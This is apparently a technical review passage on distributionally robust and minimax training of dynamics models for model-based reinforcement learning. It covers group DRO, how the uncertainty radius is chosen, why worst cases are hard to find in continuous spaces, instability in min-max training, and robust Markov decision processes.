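In image recognition, the adversary can change a few pixels and keep the label, since a slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog. In a dynamics model, the label is the next state, which usually changes when the starting state does. Suppose a push moved a block from 10 cm to 12 cm. If the adversary changes the starting position to 11 cm and leaves the outcome at 12 cm, the new record shows the push moving the block only 1 cm, which may never happen in reality. Correcting the outcome would require knowing the true dynamics at the new position.

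Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, avoided this problem because they had a simulator to supply the true outcomes. Their method, DRAGEN, trains a robot policy on new environments that it generates near the recorded ones. An environment here is an object to grasp or a background image for a camera. The method repeats these steps:

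1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each environment into a short vector and can reconstruct it.
2. Train a cost predictor on these vectors to estimate how badly the current policy will do, while limiting how steeply the prediction can change.
3. Move some vectors uphill on the predicted cost minus a penalty for distance, as in the dual formula.
4. Turn the moved vectors back into environments, add them to the dataset and retrain the policy in simulation.

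The compressed space matters because most small changes to raw pixels or surface points do not produce a realistic image or object. The limit on steepness makes distance in this space reflect differences in difficulty. Ren and Majumdar found it hard to tune how far to move a vector, so in all their experiments they dropped the radius and instead stopped when the predicted cost had risen by 20% of its range over the dataset.

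A real robot arm then tried to grasp 40 household objects, with three trained policies per method. DRAGEN's policies grasped 38 or 39 objects, policies trained on randomly assembled shapes grasped 36, and policies trained without extra objects grasped 33 or 34. In a pendulum task with handwritten digits as the camera's background, DRAGEN beat every alternative on five of seven digits. A variant that moved the vectors in random directions did about as well as ordinary data augmentation, which suggests that the search for difficult cases helped. A version for dynamics models would need the real outcome of every generated situation, so the learner would have to go back to collecting data.

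### Uses in learning dynamics

Few studies apply DRO directly to fitting dynamics models. The clearest examples use linear models and come from system identification, the branch of control engineering that fits models to measured inputs and outputs.

Park, Hanasusanto and Li (2025), in *Robust System Identification*, start from least squares, whose loss depends on the data only through the average products of the measured quantities. Their adversary can alter the matrix of these averages by a distance of up to $\epsilon$. They prove that the minimax problem is equivalent to least squares with an added penalty of $\epsilon$ times a norm that depends on the model's coefficients. One choice of norm gives ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients. For a system with one state $x$, the estimate is

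$$\hat\theta=\frac{\text{average of }x_t\,x_{t+1}}{\text{average of }x_t^2+\epsilon}.$$

If the averages are 0.9 and 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 reduces the coefficient from 0.9 to 0.82. Ridge regression is therefore a form of robust optimisation.

Park and colleagues tested the method on 20 sets of wind-speed data, with training samples of 30 to 90 points. A neural network learned the components of the signal, and the robust method set only the weights for combining them. The robust method predicted the next 50 days more accurately than least squares. It also had lower error on 500 random linear systems with five states. In simulated flight control of a Boeing 747, replacing least squares with the robust estimate in two existing control algorithms lowered average regret over 500 runs. The general version becomes impractical for systems with many dimensions, so they recommend the ridge version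 for those systems.

Li, Ye and colleagues, in *On Regularized System Identification from a Martingale Distributional Robustness Perspective*, argue that the adversary behind ridge regression is unrealistic for dynamic data. Each measurement appears several times in the regression, first as an output and then as an input to later predictions, so an error in it should appear in all those places. An adversary that perturbs each row separately ignores this and can also add errors with a regular pattern over time, which the fitted model must then guard against. Li and colleagues add the missing structure and require each perturbation to average zero given everything that came before.

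They tested this on measurements from one industrial glass furnace, with 1,000 points for training and 247 for testing. They predicted the temperature at one position from two burners, a ventilator and five other sensors. Their method predicted better than ridge regression and least squares, even with a radius of 1,000 (most of their tests used radii below 25).

Both papers protect the model against noise in a short record, which is a different problem from a change of policy. Park and colleagues prove that the radius needed to cover sampling error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of samples. As $T$ grows, the radius approaches zero and the robust model approaches the ordinary one. Collecting more records with the same behaviour policy does not reduce the distance between the recorded data and a new policy's data.

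Work on neural networks has mostly used robustness for purposes other than training the dynamics model. *UDUC* (2024) derives a new loss for training ensembles of dynamics models from contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, and uses robust optimisation only to analyse it. *Imagine Beyond! Distributionally Robust Auto-Encoding for State Space Coverage* (2025) applies DRO to the network that encodes an agent's observations, so that the encoding also represents rarely visited states. *DR-PETS* (2025) and *Distributionally Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (2023) put the ball around the model's predictions when choosing a policy, so they belong to robust policy training. *CAER* (2026) reweights the training loss of video world models towards the parts of the image that the robot's action affects, without using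 an adversary.

### Named groups

Group DRO replaces the ball with a list of groups that someone has defined in advance. For robot data these could be types of terrain, or free movement and contact. The adversary can mix the groups in any proportions, and because the expected loss of a mixture is the weighted average of the groups' losses, its best choice is always the single worst group. The learner therefore minimises

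$$\max_{g}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\hat P;s,a,s')\big].$$

In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each step, it multiplies each weight by $e^{\nu\ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's loss and $\nu$ is a small step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 0.6, an update with $\nu=1$ changes their weights to about 40% and 60%, respectively. Each record's weight is its group's weight divided by the number of records in the group.

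Defining groups by states and actions avoids the problem of altered outcomes, because the adversary must reweight a group's successes and failures together. With A and B as groups, group DRO gives the same probabilities as minimax training, whether or not the two gambles share a probability. But group DRO cannot protect against a shift within a group, such as a policy that visits only the steepest part of a terrain.

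### Large networks and regularisation

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) found that group DRO often fails with large networks. These can fit every training example almost perfectly, so the loss is close to zero in every group and the adversary has no high-loss group to put weight on. The errors appear only on new data, and mostly in small groups.

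They studied three classification tasks in which a misleading cue usually agrees with the right answer. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, on the group with the lowest accuracy. "Strong penalty" means penalizing large weights at least 1,000 times as strongly as usual, and "early stopping" means ending training before the network fits all the data.

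| Task | Training | Ordinary | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs) | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
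| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Regularisation prevents the network from fitting every example. Ordinary training then fits the small groups poorly, while group DRO fits them better. Comparisons within a row exaggerate the benefit of group DRO, because regularisation made ordinary training much worse on the two image tasks. Comparing each method's best result gives improvements of 26, 47 and 12 percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement under standard training, but it raised accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points.

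Even with regularisation, small groups had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a tunable constant. A group of 100 examples gets an extra $C/10$ and one of 10,000 gets $C/100$, so the adversary puts more weight on small groups, whose training loss is least reliable.

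Later theory explains the failure. *Contextures* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any reweighting of the examples leads an over-parameterised network to nearly the same solution as ordinary training. In a linear model with squared loss, each gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the coefficients. Only one such combination fits all the data exactly, so the example weights affect the path and speed of training but not the final solution. The result does not apply to early stopping, which halts training before it reaches that solution.

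Later experiments have had mixed results. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO usually beat a method that retrains only the last layer, with training sets of about 800 examples. Two other correction methods gained more than group DRO, which also took much longer than ordinary training. *STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters, and standard group DRO lowered the loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A variant that limits the weights and counts only excess loss reduced each group's loss by a further 34.4% on average. A large network can thus benefit from group DRO, provided training does not drive every group's loss to zero.

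The same condition applies to a large dynamics model of a deterministic simulator. If the model fits every recorded transition, the worst-case training loss is about zero for all the sets described here except a Wasserstein ball, which lets the adversary move the records. With the other sets, an adversary is then useful only with early stopping, strong regularisation or losses measured on held-out data.

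Roboticists have used group DRO to choose how much of each dataset to train on. *Re-Mix* (2024) treats datasets as groups and minimises the worst excess loss of a policy that imitates demonstrations. Policies trained on the resulting mixture performed 38% better than those trained with simple balancing and 32% better than those trained with weights chosen by experts. *ProMix* (2026) finds the mixture in 11 GPU-hours with a network of 15 million parameters, then transfers the mixture to models with up to 7 billion parameters. Both methods train policies, but the same procedure could use a dynamics model's prediction loss. The closest counterpart for world models is a method by Rigter and colleagues, which treats environments much like groups but collects new data when error is high.

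### Choosing the radius

In robust policy training, too large a radius makes the policy overly cautious. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) shows this on a simulated hopping robot, where policies trained with small radii failed under disturbances and those trained with large radii were too cautious to do well. In a dynamics model, the errors caused by too large a radius are not reliably cautious. In the example with separate probabilities for the two gambles, too strong an adversary made the model undervalue A and overvalue B, and a planner can exploit an overvalued action.

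Statistical theory suggests choosing a radius just large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with high probability. Park and colleagues found that the radius they derived from theory was far too conservative. They chose the radius by cross-validation, fitting the model on two thirds of the data and testing it on the rest. They used the theory only to decide how the radius should shrink as data accumulate.

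Cross-validation on random records is unsuitable for choosing the radius when the policy will change, because the test records come from the same distribution as the training records. With plenty of data, it will favour a radius near zero, however far the new policy moves from the old one. It is better to hold out all the data from one behaviour policy and choose the radius that works best on it. This requires data from several policies, and the result applies only to shifts of similar size.

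The coverage constant can also guide the choice of level, since a level of $1/k$ covers every policy with density ratios up to $k$. The level this requires is often too small for the dataset. With 10,000 records and $k=100$, the CVaR adversary concentrates on the 100 highest-loss records, and the learner fits their noise along with any signal about the dynamics. Setting $k$ to 5 uses 2,000 records but gives no guarantee for a policy that visits some state-action pair six times as often as the data do.

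A less abrupt option is to minimise a weighted sum of the average loss and its CVaR. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* similarly combines the average control cost with the CVaR of constraint violations. With equal weights, the objective for the ten transitions is 1.24, halfway between the average of 0.48 and the CVaR of 2.0. Every transition then keeps at least half its ordinary weight, which limits how much accuracy suffers in common situations if the CVaR level is wrong.

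The dual formulas also give the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the radius, which is $\lambda$ for a KL ball. In the ten-transition example, $\lambda$ is about 1 at a radius of 0.85, so adding 0.1 to the radius adds about 0.1 to the worst-case loss. Satheesh and colleagues use the corresponding rate for policy returns to schedule the radius, expanding the ball faster when extra robustness reduces the policy's return only slightly. Under disturbances, their policies' returns were on average 24.1% higher than those of policies trained without robustness or with fixed or simpler schedules. The designer still has to choose the schedule's final radius.

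## Why the worst case is hard to find in continuous spaces

Distributionally robust optimisation avoids a search over policies, but its uncertainty sets include distributions that no policy can produce and can leave out some that policies do produce. Minimax model training deals with the policies themselves, so it has to search for the one with the largest average loss. This search is easy if there are few states and actions and the learner knows both the real transitions and the model's prediction loss at every state-action pair, because dynamic programming can then find the policy by working backwards from later steps to earlier ones. In a continuous space, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, the search is much harder, for several unrelated reasons.

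### Sources of the difficulty

An adversary that can pick any distribution puts all its weight on the state-action pair with the largest error, and no finite number of tests is sure to find that pair. Limiting how quickly the error can change helps only in low dimensions. Suppose every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and moving each coordinate by at most 0.01 changes the error by at most 0.1. To be sure of getting within 0.1 of the largest error, the learner must test enough points that every pair is within 0.01 of a tested point in each coordinate, which takes 50 values per coordinate. The pendulum that Dann and colleagues used has four coordinates, three for the state and one for the action, so the learner needs $50^4$ tests, or about 6 million. Their hopping robot has 17 coordinates, which would require about $8\times10^{28}$ tests.

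A policy has to reach the worst state-action pair from a starting state, so finding the worst policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, often with little feedback. Suppose the model is wrong only behind a door that opens after 20 correct choices in a row between two buttons. An adversary that presses buttons at random opens the door about once in a million attempts, and until then it gets no reward to learn from.

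The worst case is harder to find when the adversary maximises the value gap instead of prediction loss, because its reward at each state-action pair is no longer fixed. In the exact form of the simulation lemma, the effect of a wrong prediction on the gap depends on the values of the next states in the model, which depend on what the policy does later. Changing the policy in one state therefore changes the adversary's reward in others. The Error-MDP avoids this by using an upper bound on that effect.

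Gradient ascent, the usual way to train a neural network adversary, can also stop at a local maximum. Suppose a policy has a single parameter $p$, the probability of pushing a box at each of two steps. If the robot does not push at the first step, the episode ends with a model error of 0.2. One push gives no error, and two pushes give an error of 1. The expected error is $0.2(1-p)+p^2$. Starting from $p=0.05$, gradient ascent lowers $p$ to 0 and stops at an error of 0.2, although $p=1$ gives an error of 1.

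The adversary cannot observe the model's error directly. If a block slides when the model gave sliding a probability of 0.1, the model may be wrong, or a one-in-ten event may have happened. Telling these apart takes either repeated trials of the same state-action pair, which are rare in a continuous space, or an estimate based on nearby pairs. Without nearby data, this estimate is a guess, and more computation won't improve it.

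### Maximising a neural network over its inputs

Many methods estimate the model's error with a neural network, such as a critic. Even if the estimate were perfect, finding its largest value could be very hard. Most networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This makes the network piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions where the output changes at a constant rate. One way to find the maximum is to solve a small linear problem in every region. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units can have about 4 million regions if it has 4 inputs, and about $8\times10^{18}$ if it has 17.

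Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst change to an input is NP-hard for ReLU networks. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is hard to check whether a ReLU network's output always stays below a threshold, even if the network has only one hidden layer and one output.

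Even approximating the maximum within a constant factor is NP-hard in general, whatever the factor, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They also show that no general method can do much better than checking every region, under a standard assumption about how long logic problems take to solve.

Finding the worst case can also be hard for a network with few inputs if it has many layers. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, study networks whose only input is a number between 0 and 1. Checking whether some input produces a given output takes polynomial time with one unit per layer, but is NP-complete with four. The proof encodes $n$ true-or-false choices in the digits of the input, so the interval contains $2^n$ candidate solutions. Successive layers extract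 the digits and test them against a logic problem.

These results apply most directly to an adversary that can choose any state-action pair. They also apply to an adversary that chooses policies when there is a single decision with a continuous action from a fixed starting state, because the worst policy then always takes the worst action. They do not show that a typical trained critic is hard to maximise. Gradient ascent from many starting points may well find the maximum, but no general method is both fast and certain to succeed. Even exact maximisation can miss the model's largest error if the critic is inaccurate.

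Some verification methods compute a bound on the maximum instead of its exact value. Froese and colleagues mention interval bound propagation, which calculates a range of possible values for each layer from the range for the previous one. Its result is never below the true maximum but can be far above it.

### Complexity of min-max optimisation

Training also involves a learner, whose best choice depends on the adversary's. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives a simple game with no stable outcome. The learner picks $x$ and the adversary picks $y$, both between 0 and 1, and the loss is $(x-y)^2$. The learner's safest choice is 0.5, which limits the loss to 0.25. But if the adversary picks 1, the learner does better by moving to 1, and the adversary then prefers 0. The three-action example with a shared success probability has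 the same structure, since $q=0.5$ is the minimax choice but not the best reply to A or B alone. The paper also proves that deciding whether a game has even an approximately stable pair of choices is NP-hard.

They therefore turn to local solutions, in which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by a small move. For smooth functions and sufficiently small moves, such a solution always exists. Finding one is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. In the worst case, algorithms that can only query the function's values and gradients need exponentially many queries in the dimension or another parameter of the problem, while finding an approximate local minimum takes a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

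The proof of the 2020 hardness theorem uses joint constraints, which let one player's choice restrict the other's. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that with such constraints, the problem is hard even if the objective is linear in each player's choice. Minimax model training has no joint constraints, because the adversary can choose any policy in $\Pi$ no matter which model the learner picks. The 2020 theorem therefore did not cover it.

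Several results cover separate constraints. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that finding a local solution remains PPAD-hard. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that an algorithm needs exponentially many queries, however much computation it does between them. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic objectives.

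The hard cases in these papers have many variables, but Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) show in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is hard even when each player chooses a single number. In the worst case, any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ queries to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, so two more decimal digits of accuracy require ten times as many queries. They also show that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class CLS, which includes finding a point where gradient descent stops.

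If both the model and the adversary are neural networks, the loss is generally neither convex in the model's parameters nor concave in the adversary's. The theorems cover this kind of problem, so no method is guaranteed to train both networks quickly in every case. But the hard cases are artificial, and none of these papers shows that control tasks resemble them. Minimax training also needs more than a local solution. In the box-pushing example, $p=0$ is a local maximum, so an algorithm could find a local solution and still miss the error of 1.

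The problem is much easier if the loss is concave in the adversary's choice. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that finding a suitable local solution then takes only polynomially many queries, provided the constraints are separate. The average loss is linear in the weights on a fixed list of records or groups, so CVaR reweighting and group DRO belong to this easier class when the loss is smooth. The exponential lower bounds concern adversaries that search a continuous space without this concavity, such as a neural network policy that searches for new situations.

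### Approximations and the direction of their errors

Practical methods replace the exact maximum with something easier to compute. To give a guarantee, the replacement must be at least as large as the true worst case. The table compares the main options. In it, "worst case" means the largest error of any policy in $\Pi$ unless otherwise noted.

| Replacement | Direction of the error | Main weakness |
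|---|---|---|
| Trained adversarial policy | Too low | Training may stop at a local maximum |
| Worst policy from a fixed list | Too low | The list may omit the worst policy |
| Worst model in an ensemble, as a substitute for the real environment | Either way, and too low if the models share a mistake | Agreement between models does not make them right |
| Critic's average score difference on the data | Usually too low | It averages over the data, and the critic may be poorly trained |
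| Critic bound with corrections for coverage and critic error | Too high | Both corrections are usually unknown |
| Penalty on distance from the data | Too high for the ball of distributions, if the penalty is large enough | The ball may not contain a policy's distribution |

Any policy the adversary finds gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, provided the learner measures its error accurately. Dann and colleagues write that a few gradient steps on the adversarial policy are enough in practice to find new regions of high error. This may be enough for choosing data, but it doesn't guarantee that the adversary has found the worst case.

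A practitioner can compute the maximum error over a fixed list of policies exactly, but policies outside the list may have larger errors. If the list consists of 299 policies drawn at random from some population, such as saved versions from many training runs, the practitioner can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the population has a larger error than the worst policy drawn. This bound does not extend to a policy optimised inside the model, because optimisation may select the kind of rare policy that random draws miss.

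An ensemble can also supply the list of possible environments. The adversary compares the learner's model with each member and picks the member that differs most. If all the members share a mistake, as the five models with $q$ near 0.892 did, this comparison will not reveal it.

GALILEO's squared penalty, which spreads the adversary's weight in proportion to the loss, also gives an average below the largest loss.

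### Replacing the policy with a critic

Dann and colleagues replace the adversarial policy with a critic because searching over all policies takes a lot of computation and calculating the KL divergence requires the true transition probabilities. A critic only needs samples of real and predicted next states.

At each state-action pair, take the largest difference between the average scores of real and predicted next states that any available critic can achieve, and let $J$ be the average of these differences over the data. Let $\epsilon_{\text{critic}}$ be the amount by which $J$ falls short of what an ideal critic would achieve. For total variation, with scores between −1 and 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, their Theorem 5 gives

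$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\big|V_\pi(P)-V_\pi(\hat P)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\kappa}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(J+\epsilon_{\text{critic}}\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the coverage constant. For the Wasserstein distance, Theorem 6 replaces the factor in front with $\gamma L\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $L$ again limits how quickly values in the model change between states. With finite data, the first theorem adds terms for sampling error and incomplete training of the model.

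Both theorems combine Lemma 4 with the critic's estimate of the error on the data. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $\kappa=10$ and the average total variation on the data is 0.01. A perfect critic gives $J=0.02$ and a bound of 9, while no policy can have a value above 10. A critic whose scores are only half as far apart gives $J=0.01$. Omitting $\epsilon_{\text{critic}}$ would then give a bound of 4.5, which the theorem does not justify.

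Training for total variation alternates between the critic and the model as in Algorithm 3, but without choosing new data. The Wasserstein version updates the critic several times before each model update. It also penalises the critic if the slope of its scores, measured at random points between real and predicted states, differs from 1. This penalty only approximates the required limit on the slope. A critic whose scores are 50% too steep can overestimate the distance by 50%, while a poorly trained critic underestimates it. The published pseudocode for this version has a sign error in the model update, which lowers the scores of predicted states and so moves them away from the real ones. The implementation described in Dann and colleagues' appendix has the right sign.

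Because the critic uses the data distribution, it no longer searches for states that a policy would exploit. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the objective "overly conservative", since the model must be accurate across all the data. The objective can also miss large errors on rare state-action pairs, because these pairs contribute little to the average. The coverage constant corrects for this in the bound but does not affect training.

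### Penalising distance instead of limiting it

Sinha and colleagues study an adversary that moves recorded points. Instead of limiting the average distance moved, they fix a penalty $\lambda$ and solve

$$\phi_\lambda(z_0)=\sup_z\Big\{\ell(z)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|z-z_0\|^2\Big\}$$

for each record $z_0$. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most $L_{\text{grad}}$ per unit of distance, the expression is strongly concave whenever $\lambda>L_{\text{grad}}$. It then has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Training moves each sampled record to its peak and updates the model on the result. Sinha and colleagues report that this takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, which is typical of adversarial methods.

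For example, the loss $1-\cos z$ has $L_{\text{grad}}=1$. With a single record at $z_0=0.5$ and $\lambda=2$, the penalized loss has only one peak, near $z=0.89$, where the original loss is 0.369, up from 0.122 at $z_0$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalized loss has several peaks, so gradient ascent may stop at one that isn't the highest.

In the dual formula for a Wasserstein ball, any fixed $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If the ball is defined using half the squared distance, the bound for radius $\rho$ is $\lambda\rho+\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[\phi_\lambda(z_0)]$.

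In the example, $\phi_2$ is 0.218 and the adversary's move has a transport cost of 0.075. At a radius of 0.075, the bound is 0.369, which equals the loss that the adversary found. At a radius of 1, the bound is 2.22, although the loss can never exceed 2. Sinha and colleagues accordingly describe their guarantee as one for small to moderate amounts of robustness.

The method needs smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU units because their slope changes suddenly. Even with smooth activations, it requires the value of $L_{\text{grad}}$, and Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the curvature of the loss at each training point as an approximate test. Dynamics models also have the earlier problem that a moved record needs a new outcome. In addition, a new policy's data may be far from the training data, and with a penalty small enough to allow that shift, the penalized loss may have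 more than one peak.

### Cycling and divergence

Alternating between a model and a critic can fail even when each has only one parameter. Suppose the true next position is always 0, the model predicts $\theta$, and the critic gives position $x$ the score $\psi x$. The real score minus the predicted score is $-\psi\theta$, which the critic maximises and the model minimises. With step size $\eta$, their simultaneous updates are

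$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\psi,\qquad \psi\leftarrow\psi-\eta\theta.$$

Suppose the prediction starts at $\theta=1$ and the critic at $\psi=0$. The critic's slope becomes negative, which moves the prediction towards 0. The slope is still negative when the prediction reaches 0, so the prediction continues to about −1 before the slope changes sign and the prediction turns back. With $\eta=0.1$, a full cycle takes about 63 updates, and the largest error grows by 37% per cycle. Training therefore diverges, even though the right answer is a stationary point of the game.

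Ordinary gradient descent with small enough steps does not cycle, because every step lowers the loss. Bernasconi and Castiglioni explain the difference using a potential function, a single quantity that improves at every step. They show that gradient descent-ascent has no such function in general, which fits the cycling practitioners observe.

Dann and colleagues argue that their method avoids the known instabilities of GANs, partly because it updates the critic and the model in turn and because its model predicts a bell curve instead of a single point. In the example, updating in turn means the model uses the critic's new slope, which stops the error from growing but not from cycling. Predicting a bell curve centred on $\theta$ has no effect, because a linear critic's average score depends only on the centre.

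Training the critic almost fully before each model update helps. If the critic's slope must stay between -1 and 1, the fully trained critic always pushes the prediction towards 0 at a constant rate, and the prediction ends up within one step of the truth. A penalty on the size of $\psi$ would also shrink the cycles. The KL penalty in the regularised game of Dann and colleagues may have a similar effect on the data distribution, though their convergence theorem does not cover neural network weights.

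Their stability test on the hopping robot compared two limits on the weight of actively chosen samples. The table gives each method's root mean squared error in the sensitive regions and the spread of that error across five runs.

| Training | Average error | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax, weights of at most 3 | 0.077 | 0.006 |
| Minimax, weights of at most 10 | 0.119 | 0.016 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.140 | 0.006 |

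Training loss fell smoothly in all three cases, so none of them diverged. Dann and colleagues take the smaller spread with a limit of 3 as evidence that the limit prevents oscillation, but this spread is between the final results of different runs, which could settle at different errors without oscillating. They also say the limit approximates a Lipschitz constraint in their convergence theorem, but the theorem contains a KL penalty and no Lipschitz constraint.

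The lower limit, which gave the best result, also weakens the adversary. Much like CVaR at level 1/3, a maximum weight of 3 prevents any sample from having more than three times its ordinary influence. The result is useful in practice, but the test measured average error over predefined regions, so it does not show which version had the smallest error under the worst policy.

### What a low measured worst case proves

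If an adversary finds a policy on which the model's error is large, and the measurement is accurate, the model has a serious flaw. If the adversary finds only small errors, the model may be good, or the search may have missed a worse policy because of its starting point, its training time or its estimate of the error.

The problem is more serious when the adversary used to test the model was also used to train it. In the box-pushing example, suppose the adversary stops at $p=0$ and continues from there in the next round. The learner corrects the error of 0.2 but has no data on two pushes, so the expected error becomes $p^2$. The slope of $p^2$ is zero at $p=0$, so gradient ascent leaves the adversary there. The measured worst case is now zero, but the error of 1 on two pushes remains. Better tests are a new adversary with different starting points, or a policy trained to earn reward in the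 finished model and then run in the real environment.

A low result should reassure a practitioner more when the adversary is more likely to find errors that exist. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw before the search. If the adversary finds such flaws 80% of the time and raises no false alarms, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to 17%. If it finds them only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 41%.

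Researchers can estimate this detection rate by planting errors, for instance by changing the model's predictions in a small region, and counting how often the adversary finds them. The two-dimensional world of Dann and colleagues resembles such a test, since they knew that the early model would be wrong at the wall and in the windy gap. The critic found both errors, but it could choose state-action pairs freely, there were only two state variables, and the model made deterministic predictions, so the Wasserstein distance was just the average distance between predicted and observed positions. This result is therefore weak evidence of how often an adversarial policy would find a similar error in the hopping robot's 17 dimensions.

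With an upper bound on the worst-case loss, we would not have to assume that the adversary had found the worst case. In the cosine example, the adversary's loss and the upper bound are both 0.369 at a radius of 0.075, so no point in that ball has a higher loss. For a learned dynamics model, such a bound requires a coverage constant or a limit on the curvature of the loss, and these are rarely known. Even when they are, the bound may be too loose to use, like the bound of 9 on a value that cannot exceed 10.

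## Robust Markov decision processes and the assumptions they share

In robust policy training, the adversary chooses the transitions from an uncertainty set, which reverses the roles in minimax model training. When there are few states, robust MDP theory gives a simple way to compute the exact worst case, but this method depends on an assumption that real environments often violate. Several of the theory's other assumptions also matter for minimax model training.

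### The robust Bellman equation

A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) has a set $\mathcal U$ of possible transition functions in place of a single one. The learner solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\;V_\pi(P).$$

If the real transition function belongs to $\mathcal U$, the policy's real value is at least its worst-case value. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) traces such models back to 1973 and notes that if $\mathcal U$ is built from random data, this guarantee holds at least as often as $\mathcal U$ contains the real transition function.

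Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, credit two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, with showing how to solve the problem by dynamic programming. Both assume that the adversary chooses the next-state distribution at each state-action pair separately, from a set $\mathcal U(s,a)$. The best worst-case value of each state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

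$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}V(s')\Big].$$

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.3, so the expected value of the next state is 7. If the adversary can choose any distribution within a total variation distance of 0.2 from this one, it moves a probability mass of 0.2 from the good state to the bad one. Each state then has probability 0.5, and the expected value falls to 5. With more than two next states, the adversary moves probability from the best ones to the worst.

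The planner repeats this calculation, called a backup, for every state and action until the values converge. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, as in ordinary dynamic programming. Chi and colleagues use a dual formula like those in distributionally robust optimisation, so each backup requires optimising only one number.

A KL ball of radius 0.087 also gives a value of 5 in this example. The two kinds of ball differ when the nominal model, the one at the centre of the set, never reaches the bad state. If it always reaches the state worth 10, a total variation adversary can move 0.2 of the probability to the state worth 0, which lowers the value to 8. A KL adversary cannot move any there, because the divergence would be infinite.

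The radius applies at every step, so its effect accumulates. If an adversary can send a robot to the worst state with probability 0.2 at each step, the robot has an 11% chance of avoiding that state for ten steps.

### Rectangularity

State-action rectangularity is the assumption that the adversary chooses separately at each state-action pair. In 2013, Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem studied a weaker assumption, state rectangularity, which allows the transitions of different actions in the same state to depend on each other, but not those of different states. If a set of transition functions is state rectangular, it also contains any function made by using one of its members in some states and another in the rest.

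For example, suppose a robot must choose between two doors, and an adversary decides which door has a reward of 1 behind it. The uncertainty set is state rectangular because it links the two choices within this state but doesn't link different states. A robot that always picks the same door gets 0 in the worst case, while one that picks at random with equal probability gets 0.5 on average. A state-action rectangular adversary could leave both doors empty, so the worst-case reward would be 0 whatever the robot did.

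With a state-rectangular uncertainty set, the optimal policy may be randomized, whereas with a state-action rectangular set, some deterministic policy is always optimal. According to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a planner can find an optimal policy in polynomial time if the set is convex as well as rectangular.

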